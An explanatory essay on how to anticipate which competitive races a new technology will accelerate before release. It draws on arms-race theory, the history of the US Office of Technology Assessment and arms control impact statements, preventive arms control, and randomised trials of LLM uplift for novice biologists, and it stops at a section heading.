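# How to anticipate which competitive races a new technology will accelerate before it is released

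## What a technology race is and what a screen before release asks

A technology race is a competition in which relative position matters and each side speeds up or spends more because its rivals do. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War are standard examples. The competitors can be states, companies, laboratories or stock traders.

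A new technology can start a race or speed up one already under way. Pre-release screening means assessing a technology's likely effects, including racing, while its developer or funder can still change, delay, restrict or withhold it. Release here means any step that lets others use, copy or learn from the technology, including a scientific paper, a trial with ten customers or a product launch. The designer, the funder or an outsider may do the screening.

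### Races and ordinary competition

In a race, each side works harder because the other does. The practical test is whether one side would slow down if the other did. Suppose two bakeries on the same street each buy a bigger oven because the town is growing. Both spend more, and they compete for the same customers, but they aren't in a race because neither bought the oven in response to the other.

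Political scientists define arms races more strictly. Michael Wallace proposed one such definition in 1979, and Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses it to argue that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Wallace required that two or more nations increase military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, and that they do so because of the military competition itself rather than domestic causes. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. On this view, it is normal for a country to modernise its forces with a rival in mind.

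Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and policy, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment would raise the total, but AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of that money does not go into weapons.

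That spending figure is several years old, and budgets may have changed since. The measure also has a problem that a newer figure would not fix. If the Pentagon had doubled its $5 billion in one year, its total budget would have grown by only about 0.7 percent as a result, far below Wallace's 10 percent. A race in one technology shows up in total spending only once that technology takes a large share of it. So Scharre's conclusion holds for arms races as Wallace defined them, but it does not rule out a technology race. Scharre himself accepts that nations may well be racing to adopt AI across their industries, and history suggests why they would care about their place. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about a quarter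 in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

Belief in a race can do damage even if the belief is false. Scharre worries that armed forces will shorten testing and deploy accident-prone systems if they expect a rival to field AI first. His most detailed case is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, whose four crashes during development killed 30 US service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, the vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case is good evidence that schedule pressure leads to skipped tests and that skipped tests can kill, but Scharre is inferring, plausibly, that a rival can create the same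 pressure. He advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it may encourage others to take shortcuts. The same caution applies to an assessor who publishes a forecast of a race.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks a different term, the security dilemma, fits military AI better. In a security dilemma, which Robert Jervis described in 1978, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In the First World War, for example, Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that added to their soldiers' suffering and gave neither a significant advantage.

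As Charles Glaser pointed out, it is not obvious why making one state safer by making another less safe should be bad in itself, and a weaker rival may indeed be less likely to attack. The harm comes when the rival responds, which may restore the old balance at a higher cost to both or leave both facing a worse kind of war than the one they had prepared for. An assessor who considers only the first user's gain, which a developer's sales material usually covers, therefore misses the effects of the rival's response.

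### Whether power starts a race

*The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, makes a bolder claim. It covers three rules that the organisation's co-founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, propose for technologists. The first is that a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. For example, nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could keep records of everyone forever. The second is that a technology that confers power will start a race. The third is that the race will end in tragedy unless the participants coordinate.

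Coordination is easier among financial traders than among states. Financial regulators can use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for everyone when automated trading moves prices too fast. Scharre points out that states have no regulator above them, so they would have to arrange any such halt among themselves.

The second rule matters most for a screen, but it doesn't hold for every technology, so an assessor should test it case by case. A cheap water filter, for example, gives a village power over its own health and takes nothing from the next village, which therefore has no reason to race. The rule is also hard to apply, because the Center for Humane Technology urges technologists to think about how their work could confer power but gives them no way to measure that power or identify the rivals who would have to react.

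In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin gives a narrower explanation of the AI race than the rule does. He argues that AI that can automate coding helps to make better AI, whereas nuclear weapons do not help to make better nuclear weapons. Whoever builds such AI first could in theory take a runaway lead and out-hack every enemy. On this account, the race comes from how much the first mover stands to gain, which differs between technologies.

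The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, describes a more general mechanism. A new technology gives its early adopters an advantage, and their competitors must then adopt it or fall behind, until using it is effectively obligatory. Smartphones, for example, were optional at first, but going without one became a serious handicap as they spread. This pressure builds only if rivals lose something by not adopting the technology.

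The essay is mainly about who should be responsible for such effects. Technologists have long treated their products as neutral and left the consequences to users. The Consilience Project holds that designers should take responsibility for second- and third-order effects as well. Second-order effects are the changes that follow once people adapt to a technology, and third-order effects are the changes that follow from those. For example, satellite navigation gets people where they want to go but also weakens their sense of direction, which nobody intended. A race is one of these effects because it arises from the way other people adapt.

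Foresight is the weak point of this argument. The Consilience Project concedes that the first users of the plough could not have predicted what it would do to warfare and religion, and it calls technology's effects on power unpredictable in general. Its *Seeing the Bigger Picture* adds that people often struggle to trace such effects back to their cause, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account afterwards. It would be unfair to blame designers for effects nobody could have known about, but it is fairer to expect them to have looked for effects early enough to act on what they found.

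### The Office of Technology Assessment

Governments have tried to organise this work through technology assessment, the study of a technology's wider effects to inform decisions about it. The best-known institution for this was an office of the US Congress. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on science, began to promote the idea in 1966. By 1970, he was defining it as the evaluation of the good and bad effects of existing, new and developing technologies on society (Kunkle, 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*).

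Industry leaders and other critics called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff went further and told the subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology. He proposed charging polluters a fee and leaving the rest to the market. A fee suits a factory whose smoke an inspector can measure, but it is harder to know whom to charge for a race, because much of the harm from one side's move comes through the other side's reaction.

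Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2001) gives its basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying technology. But to calm fears of regulation, its sponsors had come to stress a different benefit, technical advice independent of the White House and the federal agencies, and they assured members that the office would not make policy. Congress also kept tight control of it. In Kunkle's judgement, the office therefore became an information agency that answered congressional requests rather than an independent body for early warning.

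The agency completed about 750 assessments, background papers and other products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative, while critics complained of bias, duplicated work and studies that took too long for the pace of legislation. Congress ended the agency's funding in 1995, and it closed on 29 September, according to a farewell tribute in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took up part of the task and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

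The record suggests that pre-release screening can fail in two ways. An office that waits for requests will rarely examine a technology before legislators notice it, and a thorough study is of little use to a developer who releases the product before the study is finished.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of the underlying problem in 1980. A young technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it until control has become slow and costly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes several remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose errors they could later correct, and to keep several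 technical options open to avoid depending on one. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they had learned from operating the technology itself.

Scientists can take decades to discover a technology's harms. Industry had patented chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that made refrigerators safe, by 1930, but scientists did not identify the threat to the ozone layer until 1974, and governments did not agree a treaty until 1987 (Andrews, *Better anticipating unintended consequences*). No assessor in 1930 could have foreseen this threat, because scientists did not confirm that the ozone layer existed until the following year.

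*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites forty years of fairly successful environmental and safety regulation as evidence that the dilemma is not absolute. It attributes much of that success to familiar mechanisms of harm. Chemists already know, for example, what a new engine's exhaust does. Regulators have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a small number of competent operators can build several layers of safety into their systems. They have had more trouble where the risk depends on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and where the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. A race is a risk of the first kind, because it consists of other people's responses. AI often presents both difficulties.

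Military drones are an example. Commercial drones entered US airspace in 2006. According to Andrews, many strategists still saw these as separate from military drones and judged drones by aircraft measures such as payload and speed. In the first year after Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine, the weaker side, used cheap commercial drones to great effect. The strategists knew plenty about drones but measured the wrong quantity, because price and availability turned out to matter more than payload. Some people had asked beforehand whether inexpensive drones would lower the threshold for war.

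Andrews sets out the limits of several tools that can help an assessor do better. Analogy with past technologies takes little effort and suits an early look, but nobody knows in advance where the analogy will fail. Formal projection makes its assumptions explicit, but it takes a great deal of work and requires a system that people already understand well. Small-scale tests can supply evidence where none exists, though they cause delay. Even with all of these tools, some uncertainty about how others will act cannot be eliminated.

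The time just before release is a comparatively good moment to use such tools. The developer has a working version to test, so it knows more than it did during design, and rivals have not yet built their plans around the product. A company can switch off an online service but cannot recall a published method, so this opportunity can pass quickly.

### The questions an assessor must answer

A screen for racing effects comes down to six questions, and the answer to each affects the next.

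1. What exactly should the assessor examine? "AI" is as broad as "electricity", while a single component may look harmless until somebody combines it with others. The assessor must also choose the moment, as US officials had to when they prepared arms control impact statements for weapons programmes.
2. Who gains power, and how much more can they do than they could with what they already had? The strategists who compared drones with aircraft went wrong here.
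3. Who must respond? The answer depends on whose position worsens if they stay out, and formal race models, which calculate each side's best effort from its costs and prospects, can help to test it.
4. Which side does the technology strengthen? This is a question about the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack.
5. How will the rivals act? A rival under pressure might copy the technology, look for a countermeasure, skip its own safety tests or propose a truce, and these lead to very different outcomes.
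6. Which release terms would change the answers? A developer can choose who gets the technology first, how much to publish and how long to wait, and the same invention may set off a race on one set of terms and not on another.

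## Choosing which technologies to screen, and when

Assessors can't study every new technology in depth, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to study and when. They have little to examine if they review a technology early, but if they wait, the developer may have already spent the money. This is a practical form of Collingridge's dilemma. The US government adopted such a rule for weapons programmes in 1975, and federal auditors recorded in detail how it went wrong.

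### The arms control impact statements

In 1974, a House subcommittee reviewed the work of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president on arms control. Members of Congress felt that the agency had lost influence and doubted that the rest of the executive branch gave arms control enough thought. Congress responded in November 1975 with a law requiring the executive branch's funding requests for certain weapons programmes to include a statement analysing each programme's effect on arms control policy and negotiations.

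Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, set out what the law covered. He headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Government Accountability Office under its earlier name. A programme needed a statement if it met any of three tests:

- It concerned nuclear weapons, or facilities or vehicles meant mainly to deliver them, at any stage from research to modernisation.
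- It concerned other weapons or military facilities and would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year.
- It involved "weapons systems or technology" that might have a significant impact on arms control, in the view of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The director of the arms control agency could recommend programmes under this test.

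Reviewers were supposed to weigh each programme's good and bad effects. A programme's good effects were increasing stability, making forces less vulnerable, strengthening deterrence, allowing easy verification and not encouraging an arms race. The opposite effects counted against it. Nobody specified how to judge whether a programme would encourage an arms race.

The executive branch sent Congress its first statements in August 1976. The arms control agency estimated that about 70 defence programmes might legally have needed one, but Congress received only 16. Most were no longer than a paragraph and focused on the programmes' good points. They arrived after Congress had authorised the year's defence budget and just before its final vote on military appropriations. Officials explained that the law had passed late in the year and that they preferred to analyse a few programmes thoroughly.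 But most of the statements were too short to be thorough, and officials never told Congress how they had picked the 16.

The second set, in January 1977, contained 26 statements and a list of 76 more programmes that met the law's tests but, officials said, had no obvious effect on arms control. Researchers at the Congressional Research Service thought about half of the 76 needed a statement. They also wrote model statements for selected systems, which together filled more than 130 pages. The official statements still ran to only a few paragraphs each.

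The arms control agency's staff spent 6,400 hours on the second round of these short statements, or nearly 250 hours for each one submitted. The agency's director testified that they spent much of this time defending its reading of the law to other agencies.

### Why the agencies resisted

President Ford's files show that the agencies responsible for weapons had opposed the idea from the start. For each programme, the original bill, introduced in January 1975, would have given Congress a statement by the agency that wanted the weapon and a separate appraisal by the director of the arms control agency. The Defense Department's general counsel, Hoffmann (1975), objected that private citizens could use the statements to challenge defence policy in court, as they did under environmental law. He also feared that a programme would need a new statement at every stage from research to deployment.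 Officials at the National Security Council argued that if a law specified what information the arms control agency must receive, other agencies would hand over only that.

Congress met some of these objections. The final law barred the courts from enforcing it and left the executive branch to agree on one statement per programme, with no separate appraisal for Congress. Cannon (1975), in *Enrolled Bill S. 1517*, told Ford that his advisers were still split. The Defense Department, the National Security Council's staff and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the nuclear weapons programmes, wanted a veto. The State Department, the arms control agency and the budget office advised him to sign, partly because Congress would probably override a veto (the House had passed an earlier version by 382 votes to 28). The State Department nevertheless suggested that Ford tell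 Congress he would interpret the requirement as narrowly as possible.

The Council's staff argued that US defence relied on staying ahead of Soviet technology, so almost every new American weapon would be one that the Soviet Union lacked. Honest statements would therefore have to warn repeatedly that a programme might spur the Soviets to "catch up" and make them less willing to negotiate limits in that area. The staff gave this as a reason for a veto, because opponents in Congress could use the warnings to delay or defeat programmes.

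It was also an admission that they expected most new weapons to carry a risk of racing. If every programme fails the test, Congress can't use it to decide which few to worry about. To make the test useful, officials would have had to estimate how soon the Soviets were likely to respond, what the response would cost each side, and whether the Soviets were building the same thing anyway.

Fear of helping critics also largely explains why the statements were so thin. One Defense Department official told Staats's auditors, "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot." The prediction about information also came true. Defense officials who used to answer the arms control agency's questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and they sometimes let its analysts read documents but not take notes. However, the Defense Department had opposed the law and controlled the information, so it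 could make the prediction come true on its own. Any assessor who relies on a developer's goodwill can face the same reaction.

### Cost or capability as the trigger

A cost threshold is easy to apply, and the one in the law roughly matched the Defense Department's own definition of a major weapons system, but cost was a poor guide to a programme's effect on arms control. Restocking ordinary ammunition cost enough to need a statement, although it had little or no effect. Some chemical and biological weapons fell below the threshold even though they could do more damage to arms control than a far more expensive system.

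Cost is a poor guide to racing because it measures what the developer spends, while a race depends on what rivals stand to lose. Ukraine's cheap commercial drones would have fallen below any cost threshold designed for aircraft programmes. A developer can also split a large project into several small ones that each stay under the threshold. Staats found no such deliberate evasion, but officials picked programmes by their separate budget lines, so it was possible.

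The discretionary test was meant to catch cheap but dangerous programmes, but it produced no statements for Congress in the first two years. The arms control agency analysed several extra programmes for its own use in the first year, and it refused to show the auditors its list of candidates for the second. The National Security Council had to agree before any candidate went forward, so the agency with the most interest in finding such programmes could not act alone. Staats suggested treating the cost thresholds as a guide that officials could depart from if they reported the other criteria they had used.

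A simple threshold also works only if the assessor has a complete list to apply it to. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) looked at the next round and found 300 budget items that met the law's tests, but the statements covered only about half of them. Arms control officials had judged some of the missing items unimportant and overlooked others. They had worked from the previous year's budget documents, and the Department of Energy, which had taken over the nuclear weapons work, had not given them its complete budget. One programme can have several budget items, so the figure of 300 does not mean that the number of weapons programmes had quadrupled since the first round.

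AI developers have put more weight on capability. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tie stronger safeguards to them. Capability thresholds avoid the main fault of a cost threshold, which is that it misses cheap models with dangerous abilities. The frameworks also cover AI that can speed up AI research. This matters for racing because, as Raskin argued, such AI could give its first owner a runaway lead.

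But a capability threshold measures what a model can do, not how competitors will react to it. Suppose a company launches a chatbot that is well below any threshold because it cannot help with weapons or research, but it takes a tenth of a rival's customers in a month. The rival may cut short its own safety tests to release a competing product. To catch this case, a developer would need a separate trigger, such as whether the launch is likely to make a particular competitor release its product sooner.

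### Single programmes or groups

The cost thresholds also led officials to examine each programme separately. A weapon's effect on arms control can depend heavily on when a country deploys it and what it deploys alongside it. A new missile that may pose little threat to a rival's forces by itself could threaten most of them when combined with better warheads and tracking. Some critics therefore told Staats's auditors that assessing related programmes together might be better. Comparing a weapon with alternatives that could do the same job, as the original bill had required, might also help.

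The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency moved in this direction when it took over most of the drafting. Its *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977) describes a plan to cover about 72 programmes in 32 papers and finish them in under two months. In August 1978, Congress confirmed in *Public Law 95-338* that a statement could legally cover either a single programme or an "aggregation of related programs".

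Grouping made it harder to check what officials had left out. When GAO reviewed the statements submitted in March 1978, it could not tell which budget items they covered. An assessor can keep the benefit of grouping by analysing the combined effect and attaching a list of every component.

### Early research and civilian technology

The agencies disagreed about how early a review should begin. Defense and energy officials wanted to exempt research that had no application yet. The energy research agency drafted a signing statement for Ford that exempted most weapons from impact statements until they reached engineering development. The arms control agency wanted to raise concerns early enough to shape a project. The House committee had given support to both sides in its report, where it asked for reviews of early work with far-reaching implications but also wanted to avoid burdening exploratory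 research.

Staats sided mostly with the arms control agency. He accepted that some conceptual research offers too little to analyse, but he opposed exempting all work before a fixed stage, because harmful features are often harder to change once designers have settled on them. GAO later counted only 24 budget items for conceptual research that met the law's tests, out of 300. The true number may have been higher, because the energy budget did not list all weapons research projects.

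Early reviews have to allow for wrong guesses about timing. In 2006, researchers roughly estimated when specific military uses of nanotechnology (engineering materials and devices at the scale of molecules) would arrive. About a third of the estimates were roughly correct, and the rest had to be pushed back by five to ten years. The judgements about which uses would be dangerous proved much more reliable. This is a reason to start early with a short review of what a technology could do, and to repeat it when the design or the expected date changes.

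Repeated reviews need not be as burdensome as Hoffmann feared. One Defense official who had spent 20 to 30 percent of his time on the statements for six months expected the workload to fall once the agencies had an accepted procedure, because many statements would then need only an update.

Agencies disagreed about whether the law covered civilian technology. Its discretionary test applied to "weapons systems or technology", which the Defense Department and the energy research agency took to mean weapons systems or weapons technology. The arms control agency thought "technology" stood by itself and could include civilian work. On that reading, the law could cover laser isotope separation, which can be used to enrich uranium, and space satellites, which help verify treaties but also have close links to military activities. The National Security Council took the narrower view.

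Congress settled the matter in the same 1978 amendment by changing the words to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems". This described the problem better, but it could cover almost anything, including trucks and telephones. An assessor who adopts a test this broad needs a second question to narrow it, such as whether the military use would change what a rival has to do.

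Inertial confinement fusion shows why it matters whether a technology is labeled civilian. Lasers or other powerful sources heat and compress small pellets of fuel until their nuclei fuse. This might one day produce electricity, but some of the research applies to weapons. In 1978, Department of Energy officials told GAO that the technology did not need an impact statement. The next set of statements included one on it, in which officials estimated that large-scale civilian power was at least 40 years away. By that estimate, the military uses would matter long before the civilian ones.

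### Who writes the assessment

In the first round, the agencies that wanted the weapons drafted the statements. The arms control agency could have drafted them, but its officials depended on those agencies for information and did not want to become their public critics. In the second round, a National Security Council staff member edited the arms control agency's internal analyses and a group from several agencies then worked on the result, but the statements hardly improved.

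To check whether editing was to blame, Staats's auditors compared ten of the internal analyses with the versions that Congress received. The originals were longer and more detailed, but they contained little more analysis, and only a few mentioned extra drawbacks. The auditors acknowledged that the agency might have written differently for Congress. Still, the comparison suggests that giving the job to a more independent author would not have been enough.

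The agencies also had only three broad questions in common: how a programme would affect international negotiations, whether it fitted the administration's policy, and whether it complied with existing agreements. None covered whether the programme would encourage an arms race. The arms control agency wrote more detailed guidelines, with questions such as whether a weapon would make a crisis more stable or reduce the likely level of violence, but never formally adopted them.

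The Defense Department also held that "negotiations" meant only formal talks already under way, and its view prevailed. This excluded much of what an early warning should cover. There may be no talks yet about a new type of weapon, and officials could have used the statement to consider whether talks would become harder once both sides had it. Staats thought the definition was too narrow, but he did not want officials to speculate without limit about future treaties.

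For the third round, the arms control agency proposed a more sensible division of labour. The agencies that sponsored the weapons would describe each programme and its funding, since they knew the most about the programmes. The arms control agency would write the analysis, and a senior committee would settle the few disagreements that remained. This arrangement stops sponsors from judging their own programmes, though they still control the facts.

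Scientists can face the same conflict of interest when they assess their own research. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work. Authors know their methods better than most reviewers do, but they also want the conference to accept the paper. If they first consider the impact when they submit, they can still delay the paper or leave out a method, but the research is finished and it's too late to choose a safer project.

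To start sooner, Staats considered having Congress require large federal research projects with possible military uses to set aside a percentage of their budgets, from the outset, to study their effects on arms control. It would be difficult to find someone who understood both the technology and the negotiations and had no stake in the project.

### What the later statements achieved

The statements did get better. In March 1979, the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs* called them "more and more interesting and useful" and printed long extracts from the latest set. The most revealing concerned the MX, a planned land-based missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Officials concluded that the MX, combined with improvements to other American missiles, could put a large share of the Soviet silos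 at risk by 1990. They conceded that this might be destabilising and would probably worry Soviet leaders considerably. They also gave the case in favour, which was that the Soviets were gaining a similar ability and could benefit politically from an imbalance.

That is close to the even-handed analysis that Congress had asked for in 1975. But in the extracts FAS printed, officials did not say how the Soviets would respond to the threat. The newsletter's editorial predicted that the Soviets would have to find new ways to base their land missiles, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and that the Americans would spend a similar sum on the MX and its bases. The government had already decided to move the missile into full-scale development, before choosing how to base it. The editorial blamed this decision on the need to win Senate votes for a new arms treaty. If the editorial was right,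 better analysis would have had little chance of changing the decision.

Another extract covers the diffusion lag, the time between the first actor gaining a capability and others gaining it. Officials estimated that the United States led the Soviet Union in advanced cruise missiles by five years or more. FAS asked what would happen after those five years. Officials had partly answered this by warning that cruise missiles would be hard to count under a treaty and that the United States might have to set an example by making its own easier to verify.

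Secrecy limited what outsiders could learn. Since 1978, Congress had required a public version of every classified statement, but officials could delete whatever they considered sensitive. They deleted so much of the statement on space defence that it was largely unreadable. They also removed all the sections on stability, verification and existing agreements from the statement on inertial confinement fusion, although it had been written to address those subjects.

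Congress abolished the statements in an act that govinfo, the government's online publications archive, dates to 30 April 1994. The notes to the statute on the website CustomsMobile show that Congress removed the duty to assess programmes but kept the arms control agency's right to information about them.

The legal scholar David Koplow judges the whole scheme a conspicuous failure. In *Un-Repeal*, he writes that the statements took enormous effort and hardly ever changed an outcome. He compares them with environmental impact statements, which Congress had used as the model and which federal agencies had begun writing only a few years earlier. The environmental statements soon became routine, and governments at other levels and in other countries copied them.

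One likely reason for the difference is that private citizens could sue over environmental statements, as Hoffmann had pointed out in 1975, but nobody could sue over an arms control statement. An agency that sent Congress one paragraph therefore risked little more than a letter of complaint. Secrecy probably mattered too, since a critic cannot check a claim about a classified warhead as easily as they can measure the water below a dam.

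Koplow would like to revive the statements in a modified form, using lessons from environmental law and elsewhere. He hopes they would encourage broader analysis of major weapons and help Congress and the public take a more informed part in decisions about them. The case for the proposal is good, because the MX statement shows that officials could write a frank analysis when they tried. A new version would still need some penalty for late or empty statements. If the courts are unsuitable because so much of the evidence is secret, Congress could refuse to vote on a programme's funding until it received an adequate statement.

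### Criteria from preventive arms control

The American scheme started with the budget. Preventive arms control starts with the technology and asks whether governments should limit a military use before anyone deploys it. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann has worked on this approach for many years. Altmann (2020) groups the criteria under three headings:

- arms control and the international law of warfare
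- stability, which includes the military situation, arms races and the spread of weapons to more countries
- people, society and the environment

Altmann's *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* turns these into questions an assessor can ask about a new technology, including whether it could stimulate an arms race or destabilise relations between potential enemies. The approach suits early screening because it does not depend on a programme's cost or on whether a defence ministry runs it. It also covers harm outside war, which the American criteria largely ignored. If a use looks dangerous, the assessor weighs the benefits, risks and costs of limiting it and considers whether anyone could verify the limit.

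Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, applied the criteria to possible military uses of nanotechnology, from faster computers and lighter vehicles to tiny sensors and autonomous weapons. He feared that all of them would lead to arms racing and the spread of weapons. The National Security Council's staff had raised this problem thirty years earlier, and it arises even when the assessor has no programme to protect.

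Altmann's other criteria did separate the uses, though. For example, new chemical and biological weapons would endanger existing treaties, and armed autonomous systems would strain the law of warfare and make military confrontations less stable. He judged eight of 30 areas of military use particularly dangerous, including small satellites, small robots and metal-free firearms. An assessor can use a yes-or-no question about racing to make a first list, but has to measure the likely gain in power and the pressure on rivals to decide which entries need a full study.

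## Estimating how much power a technology confers, and on whom

Who gains power from a technology depends on each actor's existing abilities and resources as well as on what the technology can do. An AI model that finds military vehicles in satellite photographs, for example, may add little for a country with hundreds of trained analysts and a lot for a neighbour with ten. But the first country may gain more if the neighbour can't afford the photographs. To estimate how much one actor will gain over another, an assessor has to list the actors and establish what each can already do. The assessor then measures how much the technology adds, allows for how well each actor can use it, and estimates how long any advantage will last.

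### Actors and their starting points

The list of who might gain power from a technology starts with the developer, its first customers and the rivals of both. It should also include people who could never build the technology but might buy it, steal it or download a copy. A developer's list of likely customers will leave out thieves and most downloaders.

For each actor, the assessor records what it can already do by the best means it has. Uplift is how much more the actor could do with the new technology. A common mistake is to measure uplift against having no tool at all. A new spreadsheet program is a big improvement on pencil and paper, but a company that already owns a competing program gains only whatever the new one adds. The mistake exaggerates the gain most for actors who already have good alternatives, so it can also lead the assessor to misjudge which actors gain more than others.

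Who appears to gain most from a technology can also depend on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences. Suppose a tool raises a beginner's chance of success at some task from 1 to 4 percent and an expert's from 50 to 75 percent. The beginner's chance quadruples but rises by only three percentage points, while the expert's rises by 25. If thousands of beginners might try and a single success would be a disaster, the ratio matters more. If two rivals perform the same task every day, the difference in points is usually more informative.

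### A laboratory trial of uplift

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the technology to some people at random and leave the others with what they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help beginners learn laboratory skills. These skills have legitimate uses but could also help someone make a dangerous virus.

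In one trial, researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using LLMs. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Any beginner can already search the web and watch videos, so the trial needed this second group to measure the uplift from LLMs.

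For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

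Four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

An interval this wide includes the effect the researchers had planned for, a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, or a little over double, so it does not show that LLMs made no difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted a similar rise, from 12 to 27 percent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial was too small to confirm or exclude a gain of that size. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

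The result does count against a very large effect. If LLMs had made beginners ten times as likely to succeed, about 50 people in the LLM group would have finished instead of four.

The secondary results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also reached that goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis because low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a result planned in advance.

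The cell-growing task also shows that an assessor can overestimate a tool's effect by ignoring what people can do without it. In that task, 68.8 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a measured gain of 13.5 percentage points. An assessor who assumed that beginners cannot grow cells without AI would have credited LLMs with the whole 68.8 percent.

Even a larger trial of this design would leave questions open. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one complete project. They may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to one. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in August. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures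 as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Someone assessing a new model can reuse the design, but the 2025 numbers are only a rough starting point.

### Why a benchmark score is not power

A trial like this takes months and a laboratory, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A good score is evidence about the model but doesn't measure what people can do with it.

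In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners some of the same models that Hong's team used, but set them biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had worked without LLMs on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores available.

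The samples were small. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Still, the fourfold gain on computer tasks differs greatly from the laboratory result, even though both studies compared LLMs with the internet.

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising when they look unhealthy. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Beginners may also struggle to ask the right question or to notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and the LLM group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Even on computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than beginners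 using them.

An assessor shouldn't discard the higher figure, though. A technician who is skilled at lab work but knows little about viruses may gain more from accurate answers than a student who lacks both the skill and the knowledge. The assessor should identify which step currently holds each actor back, and the best evidence of how much the technology would help that actor is a test of that step.

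### Each actor's ability to use the technology

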